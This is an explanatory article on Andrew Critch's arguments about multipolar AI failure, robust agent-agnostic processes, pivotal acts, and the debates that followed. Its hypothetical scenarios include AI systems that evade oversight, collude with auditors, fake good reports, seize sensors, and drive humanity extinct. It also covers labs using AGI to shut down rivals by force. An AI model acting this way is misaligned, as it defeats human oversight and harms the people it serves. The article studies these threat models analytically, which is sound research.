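# Andrew Critch on multipolar failure and pivotal processes

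## What did Critch write, and which debate was he joining?

Andrew Critch is a mathematician and AI researcher. He argues that competition among many companies, states and machines could cause human extinction, with no single culprit, and that the effort to prevent this should come from many institutions rather than one. He made these arguments in March 2021 and June 2022 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people want. The Forum's posts also appear on LessWrong, a larger and less technical community blog about reasoning and AI.

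Both arguments concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Much of the writing on existential risk from AI is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do. Writers on the subject call the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it the "take-off", and they disagree about whether it would be slow or fast. They also disagree about whether the world afterwards would be unipolar, with one dominant AI-enabled power, or multipolar, with several.

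Critch earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, where he applied algebraic geometry to machine learning models. He worked as an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street Capital and as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and that long specialised in the mathematics of ideal reasoning and decision. In 2016 he co-wrote a paper on logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. In a 2019 paper, he gave a condition under which programs that can read one another's source code will reliably cooperate. By 2020 he was at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and he later ran a company, Encultured AI, while still working about a day a week at CHAI.

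Five texts carry the argument:

- In June 2020 Critch and David Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, asked how twenty-nine directions in AI research might raise or lower the risk of human extinction.
- On 19 November 2020, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch scored ten existing fields by how much he thought they would help.
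- On 31 March 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he told several stories in which AI kills everyone and no one agent is the cause.
- On 19 April 2022, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, he attacked the idea that the first laboratory with safe AGI should use it to shut down the others by force.
- On 17 June 2022, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposed that many institutions and states could make the world safe through separate acts.

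### ARCHES and the four cases of delegation

Critch and Krueger called an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, including through farming and industry, and if no group of humans could then stop or reverse the change, even if everyone agreed to try. Their worry did not depend on AGI, because a technology could be prepotent without being generally intelligent. Similarly, a virus can kill an intelligent animal because it only has to copy itself faster than the immune system can respond.

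Prepotence doesn't have to belong to one machine, either. In one scenario in Critch and Krueger's report, autonomous corporations take over finance and manufacturing, then mining, drilling and forestry, until they can sustain and expand an economy without people. Humans would then have nothing to trade and so no leverage, although nobody set out to build a system with that power. Critch reworked this scenario at length in March 2021.

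Because the report covers simple tools as well as systems with something like goals, it describes the human side of the relationship, in which humans delegate tasks to AI systems. Its labels give the number of humans first, then the number of AI systems. An institution counts as one human if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it that way.

Freight companies can illustrate all four cases. A haulage firm that uses one AI system to plan its routes is an example of single/single delegation. If the firm adds a system for prices and another for hiring, that is single/multi delegation, and the firm has to keep its systems from working against each other. In multi/single delegation, a dozen firms might share one system that assigns berths at a port, and they would have to agree on what a fair schedule is. If each firm instead uses its own systems to bid against the others for berths, drivers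 and fuel, that is multi/multi delegation. The port may then become congested even if every system does what its owner asked.

Most technical research on catastrophic AI risk in 2020 dealt with the single/single case, under the name of alignment. Critch and Krueger found this focus understandable, because that case is the simplest to think about and almost any AI catastrophe can be described as a system that failed to do what humans wanted. Researchers also had plenty left to do, since in many domains they could not yet get a machine to do what even one person wanted. Critch and Krueger called alignment the "first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent AI safely into society.

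They objected that the single/single case would not last. Suppose one team learns to direct one very capable system. Outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and the team may split over how to use it once the stakes are clear. The team can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups have strong reasons to reproduce what it has done. Critch and Krueger therefore predicted that soon after effective single/single delegation arrives, there will be many stakeholders, many systems, or both. They called this prediction the multiplicity thesis.

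The report left open whether people could then cope through ordinary diplomacy and law. It cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as a hopeful precedent, since the treaty banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage. Its counterexample was the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms interacted and made the American stock market plunge suddenly. Neither precedent is strong evidence, because diplomats had years to work on the ozone layer and the market recovered most of its losses the same day. The report concluded only, as a precaution, that researchers should study multi/multi delegation in technical detail before the world needs the answers.

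Critch made the point more urgently in a podcast interview that *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) quotes at length. He argued that a company cannot sell a powerful system that does not do what its customers want, so the technology will leave the laboratory and spread through the economy as soon as someone solves the single/single problem. By then, he thought, it will be too late to prepare. He expected businesses to fund that solution but was much less sure they would fund solutions to the other problems. He compared this to pollution, since each driver benefits from their own trip but everyone breathes the fumes.

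### The November 2020 post

Five months after ARCHES, Critch turned this concern into advice for researchers choosing a field. He began by distinguishing terms that readers of the Forum often confused. He used "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to do, or try to do, what a person or institution wants, which is single-single alignment. He used "AI existential safety" to mean preventing AI from posing risks that are morally as grave as human extinction. This definition was somewhat broader than the one in ARCHES, which covered only extinction because people can agree on what extinction is. Critch said that about half his motive for writing was his concern that progress on alignment would not secure existential safety.

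He then gave each field marks out of ten, which he called entirely subjective. Preference learning, in which machines learn what people want, got 1 for helpfulness to existential safety, as did work on keeping systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Computational social choice, which studies how algorithms can combine many people's wishes into a group decision, got 7, and research on holding AI systems and their makers accountable got 8.

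Critch gave low marks to work that industry would do anyway and that would mostly speed up product releases, leaving governments less time to negotiate treaties. He judged alignment research in general the same way, and in a footnote he said he hoped nobody on the "alignment" forum would take offence.

Critch looked for work that would help a society govern AI, and the number of agents in a field did not decide its score. Interpretability, which tries to make a system's reasoning legible to humans, is single/single work in his scheme but still got 8, largely because companies and countries that can inspect one another's systems may find it easier to reach agreements. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains groups of AI systems together, got only 2. Critch expected companies to use it mainly for running fleets of fast-moving machines. Legislators seldom demand what engineers call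 impossible, so he wanted computer scientists to anticipate legislators' demands ten to thirty years ahead and show early that companies could meet them.

A calculation in the post shows why Critch thought about whole societies rather than single machines. Suppose there are a million occasions on which a human hands a task to an AI system, or one system builds or upgrades another, and that a failure on any of them could be fatal to humanity. Let *p* be the average probability that one occasion passes safely. The probability that they all do is *p* to the power of a million, and for that to reach even 55 per cent, *p* must be about 99.99994 per cent. A million is a modest number of occasions for a world of billions of people. But the result depends heavily on the premise that any single failure could be fatal, and most failures of most systems would not be.

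Critch also considered using aligned AI directly to police dangerous technology. He objected that this amounted to a plan "to take over the world in the name of making it safer", an objection he developed in his two posts of 2022. In the November 2020 post, he urged people to think about many stakeholders and many systems but described no concrete way for humanity to die out. He acknowledged this gap in his next post, in March 2021, and filled it with only multipolar stories, some with a slow take-off and some with a fast one.

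### What a pivotal act is

People close to MIRI already called the kind of plan that Critch objected to a "pivotal act". The *Pivotal act* entry on Arbital, an online reference work on alignment to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, defines the term as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The entry calls this a guarded definition, meaning one that readers must not stretch. For example, someone with a grant to study unemployed lorry drivers might argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. The definition is meant to exclude such chains of reasoning, because thousands of other things also affect growth and hostility.

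Arbital explains the threshold with a deck of cards. Somebody keeps dealing until an ace turns up. The aces are superintelligences, with red ones good for humanity and black ones fatal. A card that changes the share of red aces from 10 per cent to 90 per cent is pivotal, even though the game goes on. A card that improves the odds from 50 per cent to 51 is very welcome but not pivotal. Curing cancer is not a pivotal act either. Pivotal acts could include making some humans far more intelligent than anyone alive, or copying fifty researchers into computers and running them ten thousand times faster than normal, which would give them centuries to solve alignment. Arbital also lists preventing every hostile superintelligence from arising.

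The definition doesn't mention force, and most of these examples don't involve it. The entry lists a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case of an event on this scale.

Raymond Arnold, who writes on LessWrong as Raemon, reminded readers of the definition on 7 June 2022 in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*. He said that the Arbital entry dated from 2015, but that he had only started to hear the term in 2020, and that it spread fast after MIRI published a set of conversations in 2021. He thought most people had picked it up from context without reading the entry, and he complained that they now applied it to anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades. One commenter answered that a delay can qualify if it comes with a second plan for using the extra years to achieve lasting safety.

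The term had also narrowed. As people came to count smaller acts as pivotal, they had fewer kinds of act in mind, until the term came to mean just one item on Arbital's list, stopping every rival. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch reported meeting at least a dozen people who seriously held that an AGI laboratory should forcibly shut down all the others, and more who joked about melting the world's chip factories. He was careful to write of pivotal acts "of the form" of shutting down other projects, so he did not treat the example as the definition, but other people did. Johannes C. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, still found many readers who took the term to mean using AGI to take over the world.

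Critch's definition, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, falls between Arbital's and the popular one. He defined a pivotal act as a single, large, world-changing act sufficient to move humanity off a dangerous path and onto a safer one. It need not involve sabotage or AGI, but it must come from one agent, which can be a person, an institution or an AI system. Under this definition, someone can want humanity to change paths but reject a pivotal act as the way to do it, as Critch did.

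## How could humanity be destroyed with no single agent responsible?

Critch argues that a process can cause human extinction even if nobody involved intends it and it makes little difference who carries out each step. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he called such a process a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP.

Critch's everyday example of a robust, agent-agnostic process is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because it recovers from disturbances. If one walker wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. The walk is agent-agnostic because the roles matter more than who fills them. Whoever is in front tends to choose the route and the others tend to follow, but they can swap places along the way and still reach the same restaurant.

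A RAAP is both robust and agent-agnostic, but a process can be one without the other. A project that survives every setback because its founder is stubborn is robust, but it depends on that founder. A conversation that any guest at a party might have started is agent-agnostic, but a single interruption could end it.

Critch concluded from the walk that, to keep one person away from the restaurant, it may be easier to talk the whole group into going elsewhere than to talk that person into leaving the group. He suspected that the same is true of AI, so that aligning or shutting down one system or company would not stop a dangerous process, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society. The example only partly supports this, because Critch had in mind groups whose agreement is fragile, and companies that profit from automation may hold to their plans more firmly than friends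 choosing a restaurant.

He explained that mechanisms cause fields, and fields cause RAAPs. A mechanism is a set of rules under which agents interact, such as the rules of an auction. A field, a term from sociology, is a social arena in which the surrounding structure explains what people want and do better than free choice or chance does. In haulage, for instance, the law might let firms undercut one another without limit (the mechanism). Every manager would then watch costs above all else (the field), and firms would keep replacing staff with software regardless of who the managers were (the RAAP).

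Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, made a similar point when commenting as tkgilbert. He advised looking at the whole market, including its monopolies, unions and any regulators that industry has captured, before looking at what particular firms do. He thought the most likely route to disaster was a market failure that might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

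Critch acknowledged that one could define some RAAPs as agents, if they cut across the boundaries of the agents they run on and keep working when someone interferes with one of those agents. He advised against it because he thought it would cause more confusion than it was worth. He wanted people to look for causes beyond the agents they usually consider, and treating a RAAP as another agent would not help them do that.

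### The Production Web

Critch's main story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Competing technology firms turn it into management software that analyzes a company's cash flows, workflows and office relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them and even settle some conflicts. Companies that rely on it heavily outperform the others, so nearly every industry comes under pressure to automate.

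The most automated companies negotiate faster than anyone else and begin to trade mainly with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One of these companies develops a version of the management software that can do engineering work, including upgrading itself. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most companies in the web, and the workers leave with generous payoffs.

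People can then no longer track what the companies are doing. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without a paper trail to audit. Courts can't help much, because antitrust policy defines harm in terms of consumer welfare, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.

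By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are too well defended, and daily life depends on them too much, for anyone to stop them. The companies no longer need to please people, and their operations gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need and machines do not. Nobody in the story decides to kill anyone, although critics later argued that the story ends this way only because the companies' software is misaligned.

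Critch labelled this version 1a and then retold it with some steps changed. In version 1b, coding software first takes over the work of engineers, in some companies right up to the chief technology officer, and a tool for management decisions arrives later. The rest of the story is the same.

In version 1c, some banks automate themselves to keep up with the transactions, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how it benefits society. But some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either do the same or lose importance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

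This version is the most useful of the four because it addresses the hope that institutions will respond to the danger. They do respond, but competition between countries undoes their work. This version also suggests where the process could be stopped. If the major economies kept to common rules, as they did to protect the ozone layer, a company would gain little by moving.

In Version 1d, factories start to cover the Earth after little more than a year. A fictional company called CoinMart launches a digital currency and gives away bargaining software to encourage its use. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are online organisations that run on code. In this story, they make deals by email for a share of the profits. There are five DAOs by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company, partly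 because some of them run anonymous news sites that leak true but strategically chosen information.

The DAOs also win people over with gifts. One builds free solar-powered houses, reaching 100,000 a day by the end of the first year, and many homeowners who might have opposed it receive free cars and yachts. Early in the second year, three DAOs start building factories that build more factories, each producing five others a day until its resources run out. If no factories shut down, one would become about 60 million in ten days. The three DAOs divide the planet among themselves to avoid conflict, and humans run out of what they need, as in the slower versions.

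Critch took no position on how fast such a story could unfold. He included fast versions partly because machines make more of the decisions in them, so computer scientists can more easily describe them in technical terms. In all four versions, the pressure to produce leads to more automation, then less human control, and finally extinction. The shared ending illustrates what robustness would look like, but it isn't evidence that the real economy is robust in this way, since Critch wrote every version to end alike.

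### The Flash War

His other fast story is about two countries that each build an AI system to watch the other's weapons and deter an attack. In one version, each system retaliates automatically with everything its country has. In the other, each country publicly orders the people who read its system's output to retaliate if the system reports an attack. In both versions, a system malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone.

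People would normally call a war started by a false alarm an accident, and Critch agreed that more reliable detectors would make it less likely. But a false alarm is deadly only because each country deters the other by threatening to annihilate it. Suppose that a false alarm occurs once a century on average and always starts a war. A detector with a tenth as many false alarms would increase the average time before a war to a thousand years. A hotline that let the two governments resolve nine out of ten false alarms would do the same with the old detector, and both measures together would increase it to ten thousand years. Improving only the detector leaves the threats in place, so each remaining false alarm is just as dangerous.

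The version with humans ends the same way only because the humans obey. An officer who doubted the alarm and waited could prevent the war, so it matters somewhat who fills the role. Critch also noted that slower wars give peacemakers more chances to step in, but he didn't think this made slower wars safe. He described a world war in which both sides reluctantly build ever deadlier robots until nobody is left.

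### Control loops and what to do about them

Critch argued that a robust process probably has a control loop that keeps it on course, as a thermostat keeps a room at one temperature. In the Production Web, the loop is competition. Slow producers lose business to fast ones, so the economy keeps moving towards automation whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether banks automate themselves or automated rivals replace them. In the Flash War, the shared process is deterrence, and fear sustains it because a country that weakened its threat would feel exposed and want to restore it. Someone who identifies the loop can predict the general direction of events without knowing the details.

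Critch compared two explanations of how humanity dies in the Production Web. In the agent-focused explanation, many agents each play a significant part and none is mainly responsible. In the agent-agnostic explanation, competition to produce gradually deprives humans of control and then drives them extinct. He thought both could be true at once, just as chemistry and biology can both describe a human body.

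The explanations suggest different remedies. An agent-focused remedy for the Production Web would give every company and AI system a strong preference against letting humans become marginal or extinct. An agent-agnostic remedy would reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways of doing business. For the Flash War, agent-focused remedies include better detectors and more cautious officers, while agent-agnostic ones include arms reductions and reliable channels for calming a crisis.

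Critch called both kinds of remedy valuable and "arguably necessary", but he left the agent-agnostic kind vague. He acknowledged that researchers still had to work out how much competitive pressure is tolerable in a given industry, and what would convince its firms that a new arrangement was more cooperative than the old one. He also thought some RAAPs could protect people, such as a market proposed by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield in which providers compete to regulate AI well, so that regulation keeps up with the technology.

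### Earlier versions of the idea

Critch credited several writers who had already described dangers of this kind. In the 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander asked who perpetuates a system that everybody hates, and answered with the name of an ancient god, Moloch, rather than a culprit. Two years later he described something very close to the Production Web, an "ascended economy" in which a self-contained network of companies runs without humans and gradually comes to disregard their values.

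Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe used the term "structural risk" for dangers that come from the relationship between agents, such as the distrust between the two countries in the Flash War. The sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents* popularised the idea of tightly coupled systems, in which a fault in one part spreads before anyone can contain it. Critch added that building such a system can be a RAAP too, because engineers often fix problems caused by one tight connection by adding another.

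Critch's contribution was to emphasize the control loops that keep these processes going and how little it matters who carries out each step. He worried that most of this thinking came from the humanities and social sciences, while technical researchers studying extinction risk paid little attention to it.

### Do firms always automate when it pays?

Adam Shimi made everyone he mentored in alignment research study the post, and praised it for showing that an AI catastrophe doesn't require one agent to take over the world. But in his review, which *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* reprinted in January 2023, he called some of its assumptions unconvincing. When a reader asked what he meant, he said Critch assumes that a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. He objected that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers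 may rebel. He expected that more work on the stories could fix most of these problems.

Adoption figures from 2026 give the objection some support. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported a Census Bureau survey in which 25 per cent of American business establishments were using AI. The share had been between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Counting every firm equally understates AI's reach because large employers adopt it sooner. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms were using AI last winter, or 32 per cent when weighted by employment.

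Using AI is also very different from handing a company over to it. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey, about a third of them at organisations with revenues of at least a billion dollars. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI for something. Only 37 per cent saw any effect on operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, and about 20 per cent said running costs were limiting their use of AI. The share who reported that AI had shrunk their workforce was about half the share who had expected it to in the previous year's survey.

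These figures don't settle whether Shimi is right. A firm that holds off on AI because it would not pay for itself is behaving efficiently, as Critch assumes firms do. Flat profits are ambiguous too, because if rival firms all adopt the same tool, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers. Prices fall in the Production Web as well. A better test would be whether firms that automate slowly lose business to faster ones, which none of these surveys measured.

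Software development at the AI companies looks much more like version 1b. Yang (2026), in the Chinese news report *Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码*, reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic, its maker, added to its products. In October the head of Anthropic's platform engineering team said that Claude wrote all of her team's code, though her engineers still design the systems and verify the results. Yang also reported that junior posts fell from 27 per cent of the company's technical hires to 9 per cent between early 2025 and 2026. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development. That recalls the point in Critch's story when the software starts to upgrade itself.

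Human oversight is also under strain at Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so human attention had become the bottleneck. A company in that position can speed up by checking less, and competition gives it a reason to. Anthropic's engineering managers remain cautious about letting agents change the main code without supervision, though Yang reported that the limits were shifting.

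Anthropic is unusual in that it sells the tools it is describing, and code is easier to automate than mining or building. The Production Web would have to run construction and utilities without people, but for now the companies that are automating their own programming need more human builders than before. Lichtenberg cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that construction employment linked to data centres had risen by 319,000 jobs since 2022, relative to the industry's normal trend. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

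## Would AI systems that serve their owners well prevent this?

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, doubted that the stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* needed a new explanation. She thought ordinary misalignment causes the disaster, because the management software and the DAOs don't pursue the goals of the people who own or use them. If she is right, solving single-single alignment would prevent the disaster.

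Kosoy could think of two reasons a multipolar world might need extra technical work. Aligned systems with different owners might ruin something they all want to keep, as fishing fleets can overfish a sea. An aligned system might also have to compete with unaligned ones already in use, so it would have to be made safe without losing much capability. But she thought Critch's stories emphasised neither problem.

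Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, took the objection further. He asked why a company would aim to maximise production if its software served its shareholders. He argued that an aligned company would also automate, join the web of trades and produce as efficiently as its rivals, but would then spend the proceeds on what its shareholders wanted. If food and oxygen ran short, its machines would work as hard to secure them as they did to secure electricity for the factories. Critch's story describes the companies' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters, tuned for productive business, and Christiano read this as a direct statement that the companies are misaligned. Critch accepted the word "misaligned", though he would have said "imperfectly aligned".

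One commenter questioned whether companies aim to benefit shareholders even now. Companies aim to raise their share price, and this can hurt their investors. A company might increase its value by poisoning the place where an investor lives, or by destroying a rival that the investor also owns shares in. Software that faithfully served such a company could therefore harm the company's shareholders, so Christiano's objection works only if the software serves the shareholders themselves.

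### The board that stops checking in

Critch illustrated his view with an automated chief executive. At first the software meets the board regularly, and the directors correct it when it drifts from what they want. The meetings slow the company down and rivals pull ahead, so the board tells the software to act without them. The software may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board answers, "Do it anyway; done is better than perfect". Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach a deal, partly because of antitrust law.

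Critch sees this as a bargaining failure between boards, with an outcome that all of them would give something up to avoid. The software followed its instructions throughout. Christiano called it a central example of misalignment, because alignment research tries to prevent exactly this kind of system, one that behaves well only while someone is checking and otherwise acts in ways it knows will lead to its owner's death. He agreed that an aligned system would not automatically be good at bargaining.

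Critch and Christiano also used the word "aligned" differently. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and thought it dangerous to round a number close to 1 up to 1, because 1 to the power of a million is still 1, while 0.9999 to the power of a million is about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. Christiano was happy to talk about degrees, but objected that the systems in the story score very low, since they could do something much better for their owners, know this, and don't care.

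Another commenter suggested that Critch and Christiano might disagree about how much work a check-in takes. If one team can do it in a couple of days, the software started out only slightly misaligned, as Critch assumed. If it takes a large part of the human effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better. Critch may have expected check-ins to stay fairly easy but become too slow for a competitive market, while Christiano may have expected them to get harder as systems became more capable.

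Several people asked why the software would not arrange the missing deal itself. An automated chief executive could explain the danger to its board, propose a scheme that left every company better off, and take it to the other companies, whose software would be reasoning the same way. One person replied that even uncooperative AI systems would have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they thought there was a small chance that others would do the same. On this view, solving single-single alignment might also lead to cooperation.

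A commenter gave an example in which two AI systems are mostly aligned and everyone still dies. Each system gives nine-tenths weight to human values and one-tenth to controlling resources. Their training has taught them to settle into a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone, and the only equilibrium available is a ruthless contest that makes the Earth uninhabitable. The commenter doubted that very powerful systems would be so bad at bargaining, because a system that chose its strategy by predicting what humans would approve of would not choose this strategy.

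### What it costs to keep human values

Critch and Christiano agreed that competition favours those who reinvest over those who spend. Critch feared that organisations with no plan except to acquire more resources would therefore displace those that cared about things like people's relationships with their children. Christiano thought this would happen extremely slowly. In his example, if the average saver saves 99 per cent of income and you save 95 per cent, your share of the world will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

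He did not show his calculation, but a simple model gives a rough check. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving, your share is multiplied by 10,000<sup>(0.95/0.99 − 1)</sup>, or about 0.69, so you lose less than a third of it. If you save only 50 per cent, your share falls to about 1 per cent of what it was. This arithmetic is not from the thread, and the model leaves out taxes and war, which Christiano expected to move far more wealth than differences in saving.

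Even the person who saves half ends up about a hundred times richer, because the economy is 10,000 times larger. Falling behind faster savers would therefore not be enough to kill anyone, unless the price of land, water and clean air rose nearly as fast as the economy grew, or someone took them by force. Christiano worried about insecure property rights and about war between blocs that save at different rates. He knew of several arguments that a habitable environment would become very expensive relative to the economy, but found none of them plausible.

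Critch conceded that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but he thought that ignoring human values could still bring a large advantage early in a multipolar take-off, when a small lead in speed might decide who sets the terms. Christiano thought preserving human values would be so small a disadvantage that competition would be too weak to matter "before the end of time", unless single-single alignment turned out to be hard. Critch expected coordination to be difficult even if alignment was easy. Their disagreement depends on the size of the early advantage, which neither estimated.

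### Would governments hear the warning?

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about existential risk, argued that a few governments could stop the process and would want to. In 2021 the US economy exceeded $20 trillion and China's exceeded $14 trillion, and the AI and chip industries were even more concentrated. Such states regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about a coming extermination, leaders would learn that they and everyone else were about to die.

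Shulman expected the great powers to respond as they had to the danger of nuclear war, which they have avoided, rather than as they have to climate change, whose harm is slower and falls largely on others. He thought there would be few enough of them to reach a deal, and that they could slow down somewhat and still stay ahead of everyone else. He acknowledged that this could change if AI let tiny companies or countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them. A later post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, sets a similar limit, saying that humanity could survive several superintelligences under human control if there were only a handful and a few governments held them.

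A commenter replied with a version of the Flash War in which the systems are mostly aligned. Leaders hand military decisions to AI systems they wrongly believe are highly competent. The systems openly recommend hair-trigger threats and sincerely assure the leaders that the threats will not end in catastrophe. When the threats are triggered, the war moves too fast for anyone to step in.

Shulman found it hard to believe that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such poor forecasters. A system powerful enough to run a nuclear arsenal should at least be able to tell its owners how likely a war was. The commenter was less sure, since leaders might assume that a system that excelled at other tasks was also good at forecasting war, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. That reply weakens Shulman's case, because an honest adviser can still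 be wrong, and people are more likely to believe its mistakes because it is honest.

Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that the United States and China would not race to the bottom. Critch himself gave at least a 10 per cent chance, this century, to a scenario in which two or more cultures gradually give up control over their technology until humanity dies out against its will. He gave at most about a 3 per cent chance to one system or group taking over the world. He said both figures had fallen considerably in three years because computer scientists had begun to discuss such dangers and governments were pressing to regulate the industry. He presented the figures as odds at which he would bet and did not derive them from anything.

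Shulman did not give a percentage of his own. He thought the two countries might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but probably would not. He also thought rogue software from more than one company or country was a substantial possibility, but he expected reasonably good single-single alignment to remove most of that risk.

### The power-seeking subculture

Christiano asked what advantage the ruthless organisations would have. Critch answered by describing two hypothetical cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A subculture develops within A that cares more about efficient business than about those values, but the changes it makes are too subtle to alarm the leaders of either culture. It makes A more productive, until A threatens to dominate B. By then A's leaders can no longer control the subculture, and B tolerates a similar one to keep up. The danger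 comes from the people in the subculture, even though single-single alignment has succeeded and their machines do what they want.

Christiano still didn't see why the subculture would get ahead. He argued that people who care about human flourishing can also invest for future influence, and that B could give everyone alive a rapidly rising standard of living using a small fraction of what it started with. Critch replied that the easiest way for B to gain influence would often be to copy the subculture or invest in it. The copies would share simple values, which would help them cooperate. He was drawing on a suggestion by Wei Dai, another writer on the Forum, that groups with uniform values might outcompete mixed ones because they coordinate better.

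To test this, Christiano imagined that the United States and China each have an industry making widgets. Critch's account implies that the two industries would cooperate with each other better than the two countries do. But an American company that gave its know-how to Chinese rivals would lose money, and competition would drive it out of business. A company that sold its know-how for a good price would prosper, and the sale would also benefit the United States. Christiano asked for a concrete example of cooperation that would let the industries overwhelm the countries.

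Critch said that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. He said the parts of each institution best at such deals would be the fast and simple ones, and they would gradually take over the rest. He then said he would gather the main confusions into a new post, and the exchange stopped there. The weakest point in his case is that his reply describes who might cooperate but not how their deals would lead humans to lose control. Two companies that cut each other's prices could pass the gains to their owners.

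### Which failure to fix

Christiano's *What failure looks like*, from 2019, describes two paths to failure. In the first, the world hands more and more power to systems that pursue easily measured goals. In the second, which is more violent, systems that seek influence escape control during a series of breakdowns. A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which alignment is harder, and society copes better, than he expected.

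In that story, people can no longer understand the factories, investments and weapons that AI systems design, so they judge them by results. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. Each time, people respond with penalties, more cameras, and more auditors to check the existing ones. These fixes work for years, but they also train the AI systems to make sure that nobody ever reports a problem. Eventually the systems seize the sensors and data centres, supply themselves with good reports forever, and kill or disempower the humans who might interfere.

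Competition also matters in this story. People are frightened well before the end, when they could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. Christiano nevertheless said that every machine in the story is misaligned, and that it is not about helpful machines whose interaction goes wrong. One commenter saw the story as a warning about the remedy Critch's approach suggests, because the society in it relies on constant oversight and still fails.

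Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on alignment research, thought Critch's and Christiano's stories were much alike. Critch's presents the disaster as a failure to coordinate and Christiano's as a failure of alignment, but Shah thought each story required both failures, so a large improvement in either coordination or alignment would make it implausible. Critch agreed, and the dispute turned to what the next researcher should work on.

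Critch wanted newcomers who would otherwise have made AI more capable to study multi/multi delegation, since technology companies already had strong reasons to make their systems do as they were told. He didn't want existing alignment researchers to change fields. Christiano answered that few people were working on alignment in 2021, that a field takes time to grow, and that AI progress might be too fast to leave the work until later. He also doubted that market incentives would be enough to solve alignment, because customers would be content with a misaligned system that appeared to perform well and passed its audits.

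That last point revealed an inconsistency in Critch's position. He had argued that companies deploy only reliable systems, yet in his story they deploy less aligned ones to gain speed. Critch replied that companies need their systems to pass a threshold of reliability, not to be as reliable as possible. He expected companies to settle for systems reliable enough to protect their competitive advantage, but thought human survival would require systems reliable enough to take part in a cooperative world economy that preserves human life. This resolves the inconsistency, but it also means that better alignment methods would help, by making it easier to exceed what the market demands. Critch accepted this. Shah still favoured alignment for technical researchers. He thought a person's own interests mattered more than the difference between the fields, though, and Critch strongly agreed.

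### The argument since 2021

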